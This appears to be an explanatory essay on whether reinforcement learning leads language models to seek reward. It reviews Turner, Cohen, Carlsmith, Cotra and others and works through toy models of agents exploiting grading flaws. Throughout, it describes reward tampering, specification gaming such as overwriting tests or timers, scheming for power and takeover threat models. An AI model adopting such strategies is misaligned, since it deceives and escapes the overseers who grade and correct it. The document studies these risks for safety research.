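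The comparison leaves out the effort a policy spends on modelling its grading. Carlsmith describes an employee whose supervisor is good at judging what will bring long-term profit and is hard to manipulate. This employee may do as well or better in performance reviews by simply pursuing profit, because they waste no time thinking about the supervisor.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an honest sales agent renews a share $p$ of its customers. In a share $e$ of cases, the database has a flaw that an agent with a good model of the record can exploit, and in those cases this agent always gets its reward. But watching for flaws distracts it from its customers and lowers its success rate by $c$. Its advantage over the honest agent is then

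$$\Delta = e(1 - p) - c.$$

If half of customers renew and the flaw affects 2% of accounts, exploiting the flaw raises an agent's score by one percentage point, minus whatever the agent loses through distraction. If the distraction lowers its score by two points, the honest agent scores higher.

The sales agent could also spend its attention on modelling customers. It could learn which ones care about price, or which ones have a new manager who has never used the product. Say this adds 10 points. By the rule that an effect of size $d$ takes about $2/d^2$ episodes in each arm of the comparison, a company with 100 renewals a month would need the following, on top of the 90-day wait and ignoring costs:

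| What the agent models | Gain | Episodes needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers | 10 points | 400 | 4 months |
| A database flaw that affects 2% of accounts | 1 point | 40,000 | 33 years |
| A database bug that affects every account | 50 points | 16 | 5 days |

Whether the sales agent benefits from modelling the database depends almost entirely on how large the database's flaws are. The agent is an excellent example of premise 3 at a company with the free-month bug, but a poor one at a company with a decent database, where understanding customers earns more reward and is far quicker to learn.

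An agent will have learned a great deal about software in pretraining, and it may have access to the company's documentation or even the grading script, so it doesn't have to learn everything about databases from its rewards. These sources help it understand how the system is supposed to work, but documentation seldom reveals unknown bugs, so an agent that suspects one has to test it. Sparse, delayed feedback makes such tests hard to learn from, which weakens the case that long outcomes favour a policy that models its own grading. If the agent grants a free month, the reward arrives 90 days later, and the agent never sees the result unless it can look up the row. Otherwise, the result only makes a small change to its weights, mixed in with the effects of everything else it did.

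Long tasks give an agent more chances to find a flaw that could decide the recorded result. If each step has a 0.1% chance of exposing such a flaw, the agent meets at least one in 0.5% of five-step tasks and in 26% of 300-step tasks. But ordinary competence also has more chances to affect the result, because it matters at every step. Length alone therefore doesn't show whether long tasks favour exploiting flaws over ordinary competence.

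### How far ahead the grading reaches

The length of an episode also limits which plans are worthwhile to a model that wants reward. Carlsmith calls terminal reward-seekers "reward-on-the-episode seekers", because they care only about reward in the current episode. If seizing control of the grading would take at least six months, a reward-on-the-episode seeker with shorter episodes has no reason to start. It would even report other AI systems that were plotting to do so, provided that this earned more reward. Slower and more ambitious plans become worthwhile as episodes get longer.

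The length of an episode is easy to misjudge. A natural unit such as one game of chess, which Carlsmith calls an "intuitive episode", need not match the period that training pushes the model to optimize over. In one test, an agent can each day either take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. If training treats each day separately, the agent should take the point, and simple policy-gradient agents learn to do so. But Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith describes, found that Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes teaches agents to give points to the next day's agent instead. In one set of five agents, two did so almost 90% of the time.

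*Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a company scores its agent on a quarter's renewals, hundreds of conversations could therefore form a single episode, and the agent would have a reason to give up one customer's renewal to win three others. If the same model later reviews its own messages and receives a separate reward for honest criticism, the review is a separate episode.

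Correcting rewards later can also lengthen an episode. If the company cancels a reward when a customer asks for a refund in month six, the agent has a reason to care about month six. Carlsmith warns that editing rewards after the fact could even lead a model to want nobody ever to change the stored number, which would give it a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely.

A training run that lasts six months cannot penalise a model for ignoring what happens in month seven. To train an agent on a company's profit over a year, developers would need many year-long attempts, and Carlsmith thinks there isn't enough time. Developers might instead reward short-term behaviour according to their own assessment of where it will lead. If this fails, the model learns to aim for a favourable assessment rather than for next year's profit. The longest tasks may therefore have no true outcome rewards,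 and the model has more room to impress its assessors when they forecast profit than when they check a bank statement.

### 4. Models already think about their grading

In 2022, Cotra had to argue for this premise by extrapolation. GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it, but could not consistently use such facts to predict text about itself. Dogs seem to do better in one respect, as they appear to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Cotra expected Alex to understand its situation at least as well as a student who has noticed how a professor's politics affect the marking. Magma would teach it much of this on purpose, since a model meant to automate AI research has to understand how people train models.

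Højmark and colleagues cite direct evidence that, without special prompting, versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

A model can know about graders in general without knowing about its own. Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world from information that tells a model where it is and what is happening to it. Coding may require little of the second kind, but an agent that works in a company needs much more. To handle renewals, the sales agent must know the date, who it works for and what is in each customer's record. The system that holds those records may also contain the row that determines the agent's reward.

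A harder problem for the argument is that training can only strengthen what a model tries. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without having tried some of the hacks that would have earned them more reward. A model that gets caught at a crude trick a few times can abandon it and never discover the subtle version that would have worked. This matters more on tasks like the sales agent's, where a company can afford few attempts. A thought that occurs in one conversation out of a thousand would come up about once in ten months.

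### 5. Training strengthens and spreads these thoughts

Mallen and Shlegeris call any computation inside a model that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern". A pattern can be a narrow reflex, such as closing every bracket in code, or a motive that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to a certain result. Training strengthens or weakens patterns according to the behaviour they cause. To predict which patterns gain influence, they draw a graph of the consequences of the model's actions and work out how far the actions caused by each pattern help that pattern survive.

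One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants only to pass correct tests does well, but when a test is wrong or the reward model gives something else a higher score, it earns less than an agent that wants reward itself.

Other motives can do equally well if their goals are correlated with reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files, where the company keeps a copy of each reward. Training strengthens this motive as long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number. If the agent learns to edit the logs directly, without changing the reward that training uses, the motive loses its advantage.

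Wanting reward may spread across tasks because it helps with unfamiliar ones. An agent with only narrow habits has no habit for a task it has never seen, but an agent that wants reward knows what to do if it can tell how the task is graded. Each time this happens, training strengthens the general motive relative to the narrow habits. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising texts, because general patterns help with every text.

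Mallen and Shlegeris also give the best objection to this argument. Developers may compute rewards in only a handful of ways, such as with one reward model and a few sets of tests. A policy with a separate narrow motive for each would then earn full reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a collection of motives an optimal kludge. It is also faster, since following a habit takes less thought than working out what a grader will reward.

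The sales agent example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose the agent trains equally on 40 kinds of work, and two of them have a bug as large as the free-month one. A general habit of asking how the result gets recorded adds 50 points on those two and nothing on the rest, or 2.5 points on average. By the same rule as before, this gain takes 6,400 episodes to stand out, because weights that express the habit everywhere also pick up noise from the other 38 kinds of work. A narrow habit of granting free months needs only 16 renewal episodes, which occur within the first 640 episodes overall, so it forms ten times faster. Once each bug has its own narrow habit, the general habit adds no more points.

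The general habit therefore depends on new flaws continuing to appear. Developers may well introduce them, since they keep adding tasks and fixing old bugs, and each change makes some narrow habit useless. Formal models of training address how quickly the general habit then spreads.

The motive that earns the most reward may still not become dominant. Mallen and Shlegeris liken their model to Bayesian inference, with the AI's starting tendencies as the initial estimate and reward as evidence that shifts the estimate without replacing it. Carlsmith makes a related point about slack, the room that training leaves for AIs that earn less reward than they could. A firm with a lot of slack keeps employees who make money only some of the time, whereas one with little slack fires anyone who falls behind on profits. A few hundred noisy renewals probably leave plenty of slack, so a motive that is worth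 one extra point may never come to dominate.

The model also omits the effects of reflection, a larger gap acknowledged in a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. An AI that deliberates about its aims, or shares memories with other copies of itself, might change its motives in ways that have little to do with what training rewarded. According to the post, reflection could be the main cause of AI motives.

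### 6. The result is a terminal aim

This does not follow from the other five premises. They concern which behaviour earns reward and which thoughts help produce it, and different motives can lead to the same thoughts.

Premises 1 to 5 can be true of agents with four different motives. Suppose that, before each message, the sales agent considers what the script will read on day 90. It may want the row to read "renewed" for its own sake. It may want to stay in use, and expect the company to replace agents with poor results. It may have a distant goal that requires power, and be waiting for a chance to pursue it. Or it may be trying to help, believing that the company wants whatever it rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how this last motive could arise when a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to write a fixed answer for a faulty test. Training might then change the model's belief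 about what the developers want without changing its wish to help.

A single late reward cannot even separate two agents that both want something very like reward. Redwood Research describes an agent that cares, at each step, only about the return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards in $G_t$, the return from step $t$. If the only reward is $R$ at the end and there is no discount, then $G_t = R$ at every step. An agent that cares only about the return credited to its current action then behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. The two could behave differently if developers started to reward steps separately, and they might pose different risks, because it is very hard to seize control of anything with one action.

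A further argument for premise 6 is that a model that pursues reward as a means to another goal has to keep some mechanism for stopping when reward no longer serves that goal. If this never happens in training, the mechanism goes unused and may disappear, leaving a model that just pursues reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call this "the instrumental becomes the terminal" and list it among the considerations that could make one motivation more likely than another. But even if the mechanism does disappear, the model need not end up wanting reward. Redwood Research argues that a desire to be selected, or to keep influencing what the model does, is about as simple and about as likely. Developers' tests may even favour these alternatives, because a model that wants to stay in use has a reason to look good in tests that carry no reward.

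Carlsmith calls terminal reward-seeking a "substantive" hypothesis that the structure of training does not settle. Carlsmith still thinks it deserves special attention because it would produce well-rewarded behaviour and because training can eliminate many alternative motivations. For example, a model driven by curiosity will lose reward whenever developers train it in an environment where curiosity isn't rewarded. Carlsmith's much-quoted estimate of about 25% is for scheming, in which the model seeks reward only as a means to power, and not for terminal reward-seeking.

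Cotra doesn't rely on premise 6 either. Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated set of motives instead of a simple desire for reward, and expects a takeover attempt in both cases. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, likewise lists reward as one of several candidate goals. Another is a set of proxies that correlate with reward in training but diverge from it in new settings.

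To support premise 6, researchers need situations in which these motives lead to different choices. For example, they could offer a model a high reward for plainly bad behaviour and truthfully tell it that the developers will withdraw it from use if it accepts. A model that wants reward on the current episode should accept, while a model that wants to stay in use should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, which is difficult to ensure.

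## Why might reward never become the target?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that people infer far too much about a trained model's aims from the fact that training favours whatever earns reward. The case for reward-seeking starts from this fact, but a reward changes a model's habits, and the new habits may have nothing to do with reward. In 2022, Turner expected intelligent agents to care only weakly about reward and more about other things.

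### What a reward does to a model

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that anyone would want. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements. Each press therefore strengthens rules such as "if rubbish is in the middle of the view, grab it."

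Later, the robot learns that the button causes these updates, and it could now press the button itself. But it makes decisions using the rules that earlier presses strengthened, which are about rubbish. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because doing that would only make it more likely to press the button again.

An AI system might avoid pursuing reward in order to protect the goals it already has. A robot that wants the rubbish put away can work out that pressing its reward button would gradually make it want button presses instead, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner thinks people avoid hooking themselves up to a source of pure pleasure for the same reason. They care about their dogs, for example, and would stop caring about them if they did it.

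One could object that the robot may have been expecting a reward all along when it put rubbish away, and that training strengthened this thought. Turner replies that if the room's walls were blue, nobody would worry that the robot was putting rubbish away for the sake of blue walls, and asks why we should assume that it does so for the sake of reward. Training can strengthen a thought about reward only if something has already caused the robot to have it.

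Turner's original essay described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The policy gradient derived earlier supports this correction, since it adjusts the probabilities of actions.

But the original description is nearly right for a language model that reasons in writing, because its written thoughts are also actions. If the sales agent writes "the script will read this row" before it sends a message, and the customer renews, the update makes both the sentence and the message more likely.

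### Selecting for reward selects for other things too

Turner argued mainly against the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. Textbooks encourage this belief by describing the agent's job as maximizing a numerical signal. By Turner's account, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told an alignment workshop that trained policies would maximize reward by default and was incredulous when Turner disagreed, though he later seemed to soften the claim.

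Turner gives evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it did not produce humans whose overriding aim is to do so. So selecting for an outcome doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it.

Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. As with the three sales agents that earn the same rewards, selection alone doesn't favour any one of these aims.

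Some mathematical results do seem to make reward the target. Certain algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimate $V(s)$ for every situation $s$ and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each round of updates spreads the effect of a large reward one step further back, so after 1,000 rounds it can affect a choice made 1,000 steps before the reward. Turner writes that if taking a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, this algorithm would eventually send the agent there to take it.

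But such guarantees depend on the algorithm trying every possible action. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so sensible agents don't explore this way, and the guarantees don't apply to them.

None of this shows that reward can't become a model's aim, and Turner doesn't claim that it does. Turner grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that training on many kinds of task could favour thoughts about reward. Turner also admits to not having yet analysed what happens when a pretrained language model is trained with reinforcement learning, which is now the case that matters most.

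### Would training find reward-seeking anyway?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything, but thought Turner had dismissed reward-seeking too quickly. Like Cotra, he expected that once a model understands the world well, it would score higher by choosing whatever brings reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights step by step, should then move it towards the higher-scoring policy.

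Turner wrote that nobody had offered a good mechanism by which training would produce reward optimizers. Christiano replied that if one result of training scores higher than another, that is already a strong reason to expect it. In Turner's view, this gives a reason to expect reward-seeking without explaining how training would produce it, and there may be no way for training to do so.

Turner illustrated the point with an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. At the end of a maze there is a blueberry worth 100. If the agent enters the maze with probability $p$ and always finds the blueberry when it does, its average reward is $J = 100p + (1 - p)$. With one weight $\theta$ controlling the choice through the usual S-shaped curve, the push towards the maze is

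$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 99\, p(1-p).$$

The push is about 25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 10^{-6}$, where the agent completes an average of a million episodes before it sees its first blueberry. Turner's agent also understands its own training well enough to foresee that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries instead of raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and training has no chance to change its goal.

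Another commenter thought this agent was odd, because if it can predict how a reward would change it, it can also predict the reward and should go and get it. Whether it does depends on how it ranks its plans. It will enter the maze if it ranks them by expected reward, but stay out if it ranks them by expected raspberries. Turner's example assumes an agent that ranks plans by raspberries, so it shows that such an agent could protect its aim, but not that training would produce one.

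Christiano's other example was GPT-3, an early large language model. Such a network starts training with no thoughts about what words mean, but gradient descent produces them because they improve its predictions. Christiano asked why it couldn't produce thoughts about reward in the same way. Turner replied that predicting text gives the network an exact correction for each word, whereas reinforcement learning can only use what the agent happens to try.

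This distinction is fair, and it matters a great deal when rewards are sparse. But it is less of an obstacle for a model that has already read about reward, because the model only has to try acting on the idea occasionally. Christiano's objection therefore applies more strongly to today's language models than to the robot in Turner's example.

They also disagreed about the human comparison. If the brain learns by reinforcement and people still care mainly about their friends and families, such learning seems able to produce aims other than reward. Christiano doubted that human motivation comes purely from reinforcement. As for evolution, he noted that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, which further selection would probably strengthen.

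Evolution shows that selection doesn't always produce creatures that pursue what it selects for. But it's a poor guide to how often language models come to pursue reward, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to act on, while a language model already has a detailed concept of a grader when reinforcement learning begins.

### Learners that plan

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These include REINFORCE, the basic update derived earlier; PPO, a refinement that discourages large changes to the policy in one update; and GRPO. Developers mostly train language models with methods like these, so the essay is still relevant to language models.

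A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly from the rewards that followed it. A model-based method learns to predict what actions lead to and uses those predictions to choose an action. The difference is easy to see when something changes. A person who is told that their cheese has moved can walk straight to the new place, but a mouse has to go to the old place a few times before it gives up.

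A planner that uses predicted reward chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t + \hat r_{t+1} + \dots \,\big|\, s_t, a\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is its prediction of reward. Reward is part of every decision such an agent makes, because its designers wrote the program that way. In a policy gradient, the reward appears only in the training update, and once training stops it plays no further part. So Turner's argument that nothing makes reward the goal fails for this planner, and people who picture AI as a planner of this kind have good reason to expect it to pursue reward.

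A planning agent pursues what it predicts will be rewarded. If a sales agent has only connected reward with renewals, it will plan for renewals. It will plan for the database row only if it has worked out that the row determines its reward.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Turner's exceptions cover too much of the field to set aside. One of them is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. With enough search, errors in the network's judgments no longer affect which move the program chooses, and it plays for the true reward, which is winning. Gwern pointed out that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make victory safer, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory.

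Turner wasn't persuaded, because the network's judgments are a learned stand-in for reward and most of AlphaZero's skill comes from building on them. If the search worked mainly on the reward signal itself, Turner would agree that reward was the target. The disagreement hardly matters in chess, where winning and the signal for winning always coincide, so AlphaZero's play can't show which of them it "wants".

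Gwern's other objection is more damaging, because it concerns the methods Turner kept. A model-free method can train a network that behaves like a model-based learner. Suppose a machine has two levers, and only the left one usually pays. REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps which lever usually pays, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its weights.

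If a network has a memory and receives a record of its recent rewards, the same method can train it to work out which of two levers gives reward, even when the levers swap from time to time. After a swap, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the other one, although its weights stay fixed.

Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that the levers have just swapped is one in 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely if they have swapped ($0.8/0.2 = 4$), so it multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Five failures multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. A network that maximizes its reward should therefore switch after about five failures, the same number as in Gwern's illustration.

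The four cases differ in where reward comes in:

| Learner | How it chooses | Where reward comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network trained by REINFORCE | By fixed habit | Only in training updates |
| Planner with predicted reward | By comparing the predicted rewards of its options | In every decision |
| AlphaZero | By searching moves and judging positions | In training, and in the search when it reaches the end of a game |
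| Network that remembers its rewards | By inferring what currently pays | In training updates and in what the network observes |

Whether a language model resembles the simple network or the one with a memory depends partly on what it reads. It has a memory, since it can read everything earlier in the episode, but an outcome reward normally goes to the training algorithm and never appears in the model's text. A coding agent that can run its own tests reads results that are close to its reward and can adapt to them, while the sales agent gets no such feedback.

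Later theory also makes the two kinds of learning harder to separate. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model can be recovered from the agent's policy, and it must be more accurate for the agent to perform better or achieve more complex goals. A capable sales agent must therefore be able to predict a good deal about its customers, even if it was trained with a model-free method. Whether it uses those predictions to pursue reward depends on its goals, which the theorem doesn't determine.

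Another objection is that, whatever a trained policy wants, engineers will eventually build systems that plan for reward if planning scores better than a collection of habits. Engineers want methods that score well on many tasks without much computing power. This is a good reason not to assume that today's methods will last. But engineers select for systems that do well on tests and sell well to customers, so Turner's point about selection applies to them too. They may get a system that is very good at tasks, and they will have some reason to reject one that obviously cares more about its score than about the tasks.

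### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

The most detailed argument that advanced agents will pursue the reward signal concerns a learner that plans. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observation. They concluded that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents.

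In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The box is always right, so a badly chosen goal can't explain the agent's behavior.

The agent now has two explanations for its past rewards. The "distal" explanation is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" one is that reward equals the number the camera sees. Both fit the evidence so far, but the best plan depends on which is correct, so the agent benefits from finding out. It can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent receives 1, the distal explanation is wrong. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and to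 stop anyone from interfering.

If the designers show the agent examples of rewards produced by the paper in front of the camera, and press a button to mark them as false, the agent can adopt a slightly longer explanation, that reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Any correction has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the agent can always suppose that the channel is what matters. Cohen allows that enough corrections might make the proximal explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it, and would like people to study this.

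How much is the test worth? Picture a sales agent that handles one customer after another and sees the reward for each. It earns 0.5 per customer on average, and it suspects, with probability $q$, that editing the database row would earn it 1 every time. A test costs it one customer's expected reward. With $n$ customers still to come, the test pays if

$$q \times 0.5 \times n > 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{1}{n}.$$

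If the agent has 1,000 customers ahead, a suspicion of just over 0.1% is enough. With ten customers, it needs more than 10%, and with one, certainty would only let it break even. This is why Cohen and colleagues' argument is about agents that plan over the long term, and why they discuss short-sighted agents as a possible remedy.

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends each of them and describes agents for which some would fail. The last column gives a judgment about a language model that learns through a policy gradient:

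| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks such as chess, which an agent can master without asking where reward comes from | Has the ability, but may not use it this way |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents with built-in pessimism, or a strong pull towards imitating people | Not built in, though training could produce it |
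| 3. It has no large bias against the idea that the signal itself is the goal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards | Mostly holds, as pretraining covers scripts and databases |
| 4. It can test the idea cheaply | Short-sighted agents, and agents that no longer learn | Usually fails if the model never sees its reward |
| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent in a sealed room with its operator | Depends on its tools and access |
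| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | Agents that are not far beyond human ability | Depends on how capable it is |

The first four lead to an agent that tests its reward and then wants to control it, and the last two concern whether the agent would succeed.

The fourth assumption is the weakest for the sales agent as described so far, because an agent that never sees its reward can't learn from a test. Training could still reinforce an agent that happened to edit the row, but this would be the slow trial and error that Turner describes rather than a deliberate experiment.

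The second assumption is also doubtful. Training with a policy gradient doesn't build in a planner that weighs the value of information, although Gwern's levers show that it can produce something similar. Developers often penalise a language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which began as an imitation of human text. Cohen thinks this penalty might accidentally make the second assumption false, but expects it to become much less useful once AI surpasses people at most things.

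Companies could make both assumptions more realistic by letting an agent keep learning at work, showing it its results and giving it a memory that lasts from one customer to the next. The agent would then be much closer to the one that Cohen and colleagues analysed. Cohen expects developers to want this because agents that keep learning are more useful. He estimates, leaning towards optimism, a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent will violate at least one assumption if its builders don't try to make it do so.

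Cohen also replied directly to Turner, using the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what raises the score and the remaining attempts doing it. Cohen argues that such an agent is trying to get reward, however its behavior is described. An agent that earns reward extremely well across many different settings must be able to use this strategy, and Cohen sees no reason why it would do so only in games. He accepts that an agent trained only on chess could want to win rather than to get reward.

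Critics answered that an agent can use the score to learn how to play without wanting the score for its own sake. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it. Similarly, a keen player studies the score but doesn't want points that come from cheating. Cohen responded that the agent's deeper motive doesn't affect the argument, because an agent that treats reward as its evidence of success and then pursues success is deliberately optimizing reward.

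An agent's motive matters when the agent can cheat, which is the case in dispute. Two players with different motives who learn equally well from the score will behave identically until one of them finds a way to edit it. Cohen's video games show that general agents need to pay close attention to feedback, but they show that feedback becomes the goal only if the agent has no other source of goals. Cohen and colleagues' idealised agent has no other source, whereas a language model has absorbed many human aims before its first reward and can read an instruction describing the task.

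### What Turner took back

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) defends his earlier view against people who questioned it because models were often hacking their tests by 2025. He argues that the phrase "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking researchers have observed is specification gaming.

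Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, that a model would start to think about reward only after training had given it other aims. In the same way, people learn to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Turner admits to not having understood them well enough in 2022, while still thinking of a robot with a button.

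This part explained why thoughts about reward wouldn't be there for training to strengthen, so the case is weaker without it. The argument that reward is not by definition the goal still holds, but it leaves open whether training makes reward the goal.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than before, for three reasons. The first, which follows from the withdrawn argument, is that a model that already has the concept of reward may act on it, and training can then reinforce this. The second is that models have read many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and a model that thinks of itself as a clever AI may do the same. The third is that language models have turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so someone who wanted a model to put reward first could probably just tell or train it to.

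The last of these concerns models that people deliberately train to seek reward, so it tells us little about the effects of delayed rewards alone. The stories could matter more. If a model's first thoughts about reward come from them, even slight reinforcement during training might be enough to turn a role it plays into a habit.

Turner still maintains that nothing in the definition of reward makes it the target, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly optimize the reward signal. The last claim is a prediction, and Turner says it would be refuted by evidence that models become reward optimizers without anyone instructing or training them to.

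Some readers doubted that the two behaviours are as distinct as Turner suggests. In the comments on the 2025 essay, one reader described a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another saw the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, and not as part of the reward function. On this view, the model tampered with the evidence but not the scoring rule. This matches the distinction Everitt and colleagues draw between two kinds of tampering, both of which go beyond finding an odd solution to the task.

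A different commenter described models such as o3 as optimizing reward in a weak sense. They want to "solve the task", but their idea of the task is closer to what the tests check than to what the user meant, and can include tampering with the tests. The commenter doubted that o3 would take control of its own reward signal if it could. But if the trend continued, this weaker tendency could cause many of the same problems.

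Turner's prediction can therefore be true even if models seek reward in the sense that Højmark and colleagues use. A sales agent that gives out free months to satisfy the script may have no interest in the number that the training algorithm uses, which is what Turner's claim is about. The company would have much the same trouble with the agent whether or not it cared about that number.

### Eight trials in 33,000

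For evidence, Turner relies on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers trained Claude on a series of tasks in which gaming the evaluation increased its reward. In the early tasks, this meant telling users what they wanted to hear. Later tasks involved more serious gaming, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. They wanted to test whether training on the earlier forms of gaming would lead the model to tamper with its reward without any training on tampering itself.

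By Turner's count, Claude changed the reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or one in 4,125, even though the function was plainly broken. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 2,000.

A model that leaves an exposed reward function alone more than 99.9% of the time does not fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The result is stronger evidence because the researchers had tried to lead the model towards tampering. Training that rewards dishonest shortcuts evidently doesn't have to produce a general drive to control reward.

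The reason the model held back is less clear. It may have had no interest in reward, but it may also have missed the opportunity or expected to be caught. The eight edits are ambiguous too, since a model might change a broken function to repair it. Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable way to establish why a model acted as it did, and that the study tests only tampering. A model could seek reward in everything it does without ever touching the code. Researchers have since tested for reward-seeking more directly by changing what newer models believe about their graders.

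The rate also describes the model before anyone rewarded it for tampering. The blueberry can't change Turner's raspberry agent because the agent never enters the maze, but Claude did tamper, about once in 4,000 attempts. In a training run with 512 episodes per update, as in Yang and colleagues' work, tampering would occur about once every eight updates. If it earned an unusually high reward, the policy gradient would make it more likely the next time. At the same rate, a company that trains on 100 renewals a month would wait more than three years for its first case.

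## When does training favour reward-seeking over task skill?

A thought about the grader that occurs once in thousands of attempts may disappear or become dominant, depending on how much it raises the reward and how soon the agent can do equally well without it. Several researchers have written equations for how strategies compete during training, and the simplest case has one task and two of them.

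### One task, two strategies

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same kind of task over and over. In 1% of attempts, it first reasons about what the grader will check, and it succeeds in 60% of these. In the rest, it follows a task heuristic, a learned way of doing the work without any thought of grading, and succeeds 30% of the time. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with reward reasoning, and let $q_r$ and $q_h$ be the success rates of reward reasoning and the heuristic. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. Here it is

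$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(q_r - q_h).$$

The equation is simpler in terms of the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p}{1-p} = q_r - q_h.$$

With a gap of 0.3, each unit of time (an arbitrary amount of training) multiplies the odds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. The odds start at 1 to 99 and must grow 99-fold to become even, which takes $\ln 99 / 0.3$, or about 15 units of time.

But the agent's heuristic usually improves in the meantime. Suppose its success rate climbs steadily from 30% to 60% over 20 time units. Its gap with reward reasoning then averages 0.15, so the log-odds rise by only 3, and reward reasoning stops spreading at 17% of attempts. If the heuristic improves further, reward reasoning becomes rarer again. Reward reasoning reaches half of attempts only if the heuristic takes more than about 31 time units to catch up.

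A plain policy gradient makes the starting rate matter more. If one weight $\theta$ sets the log-odds, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)(q_r - q_h).$$

The extra factor $p(1-p)$, which also kept Turner's raspberry agent away from the blueberry, is tiny while reward reasoning is rare. With the gap held at 0.3, the time to even odds is:

| Starting rate of reward reasoning | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
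|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 15 | 361 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 3,376 |

The two columns use different units of time, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate adds about eight time units under the replicator equation, but multiplies the time by eight or nine under the policy gradient. It isn't obvious which describes a large language model better, because its decisions share weights and practical training methods rescale the updates.

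### Traits that rise with reward

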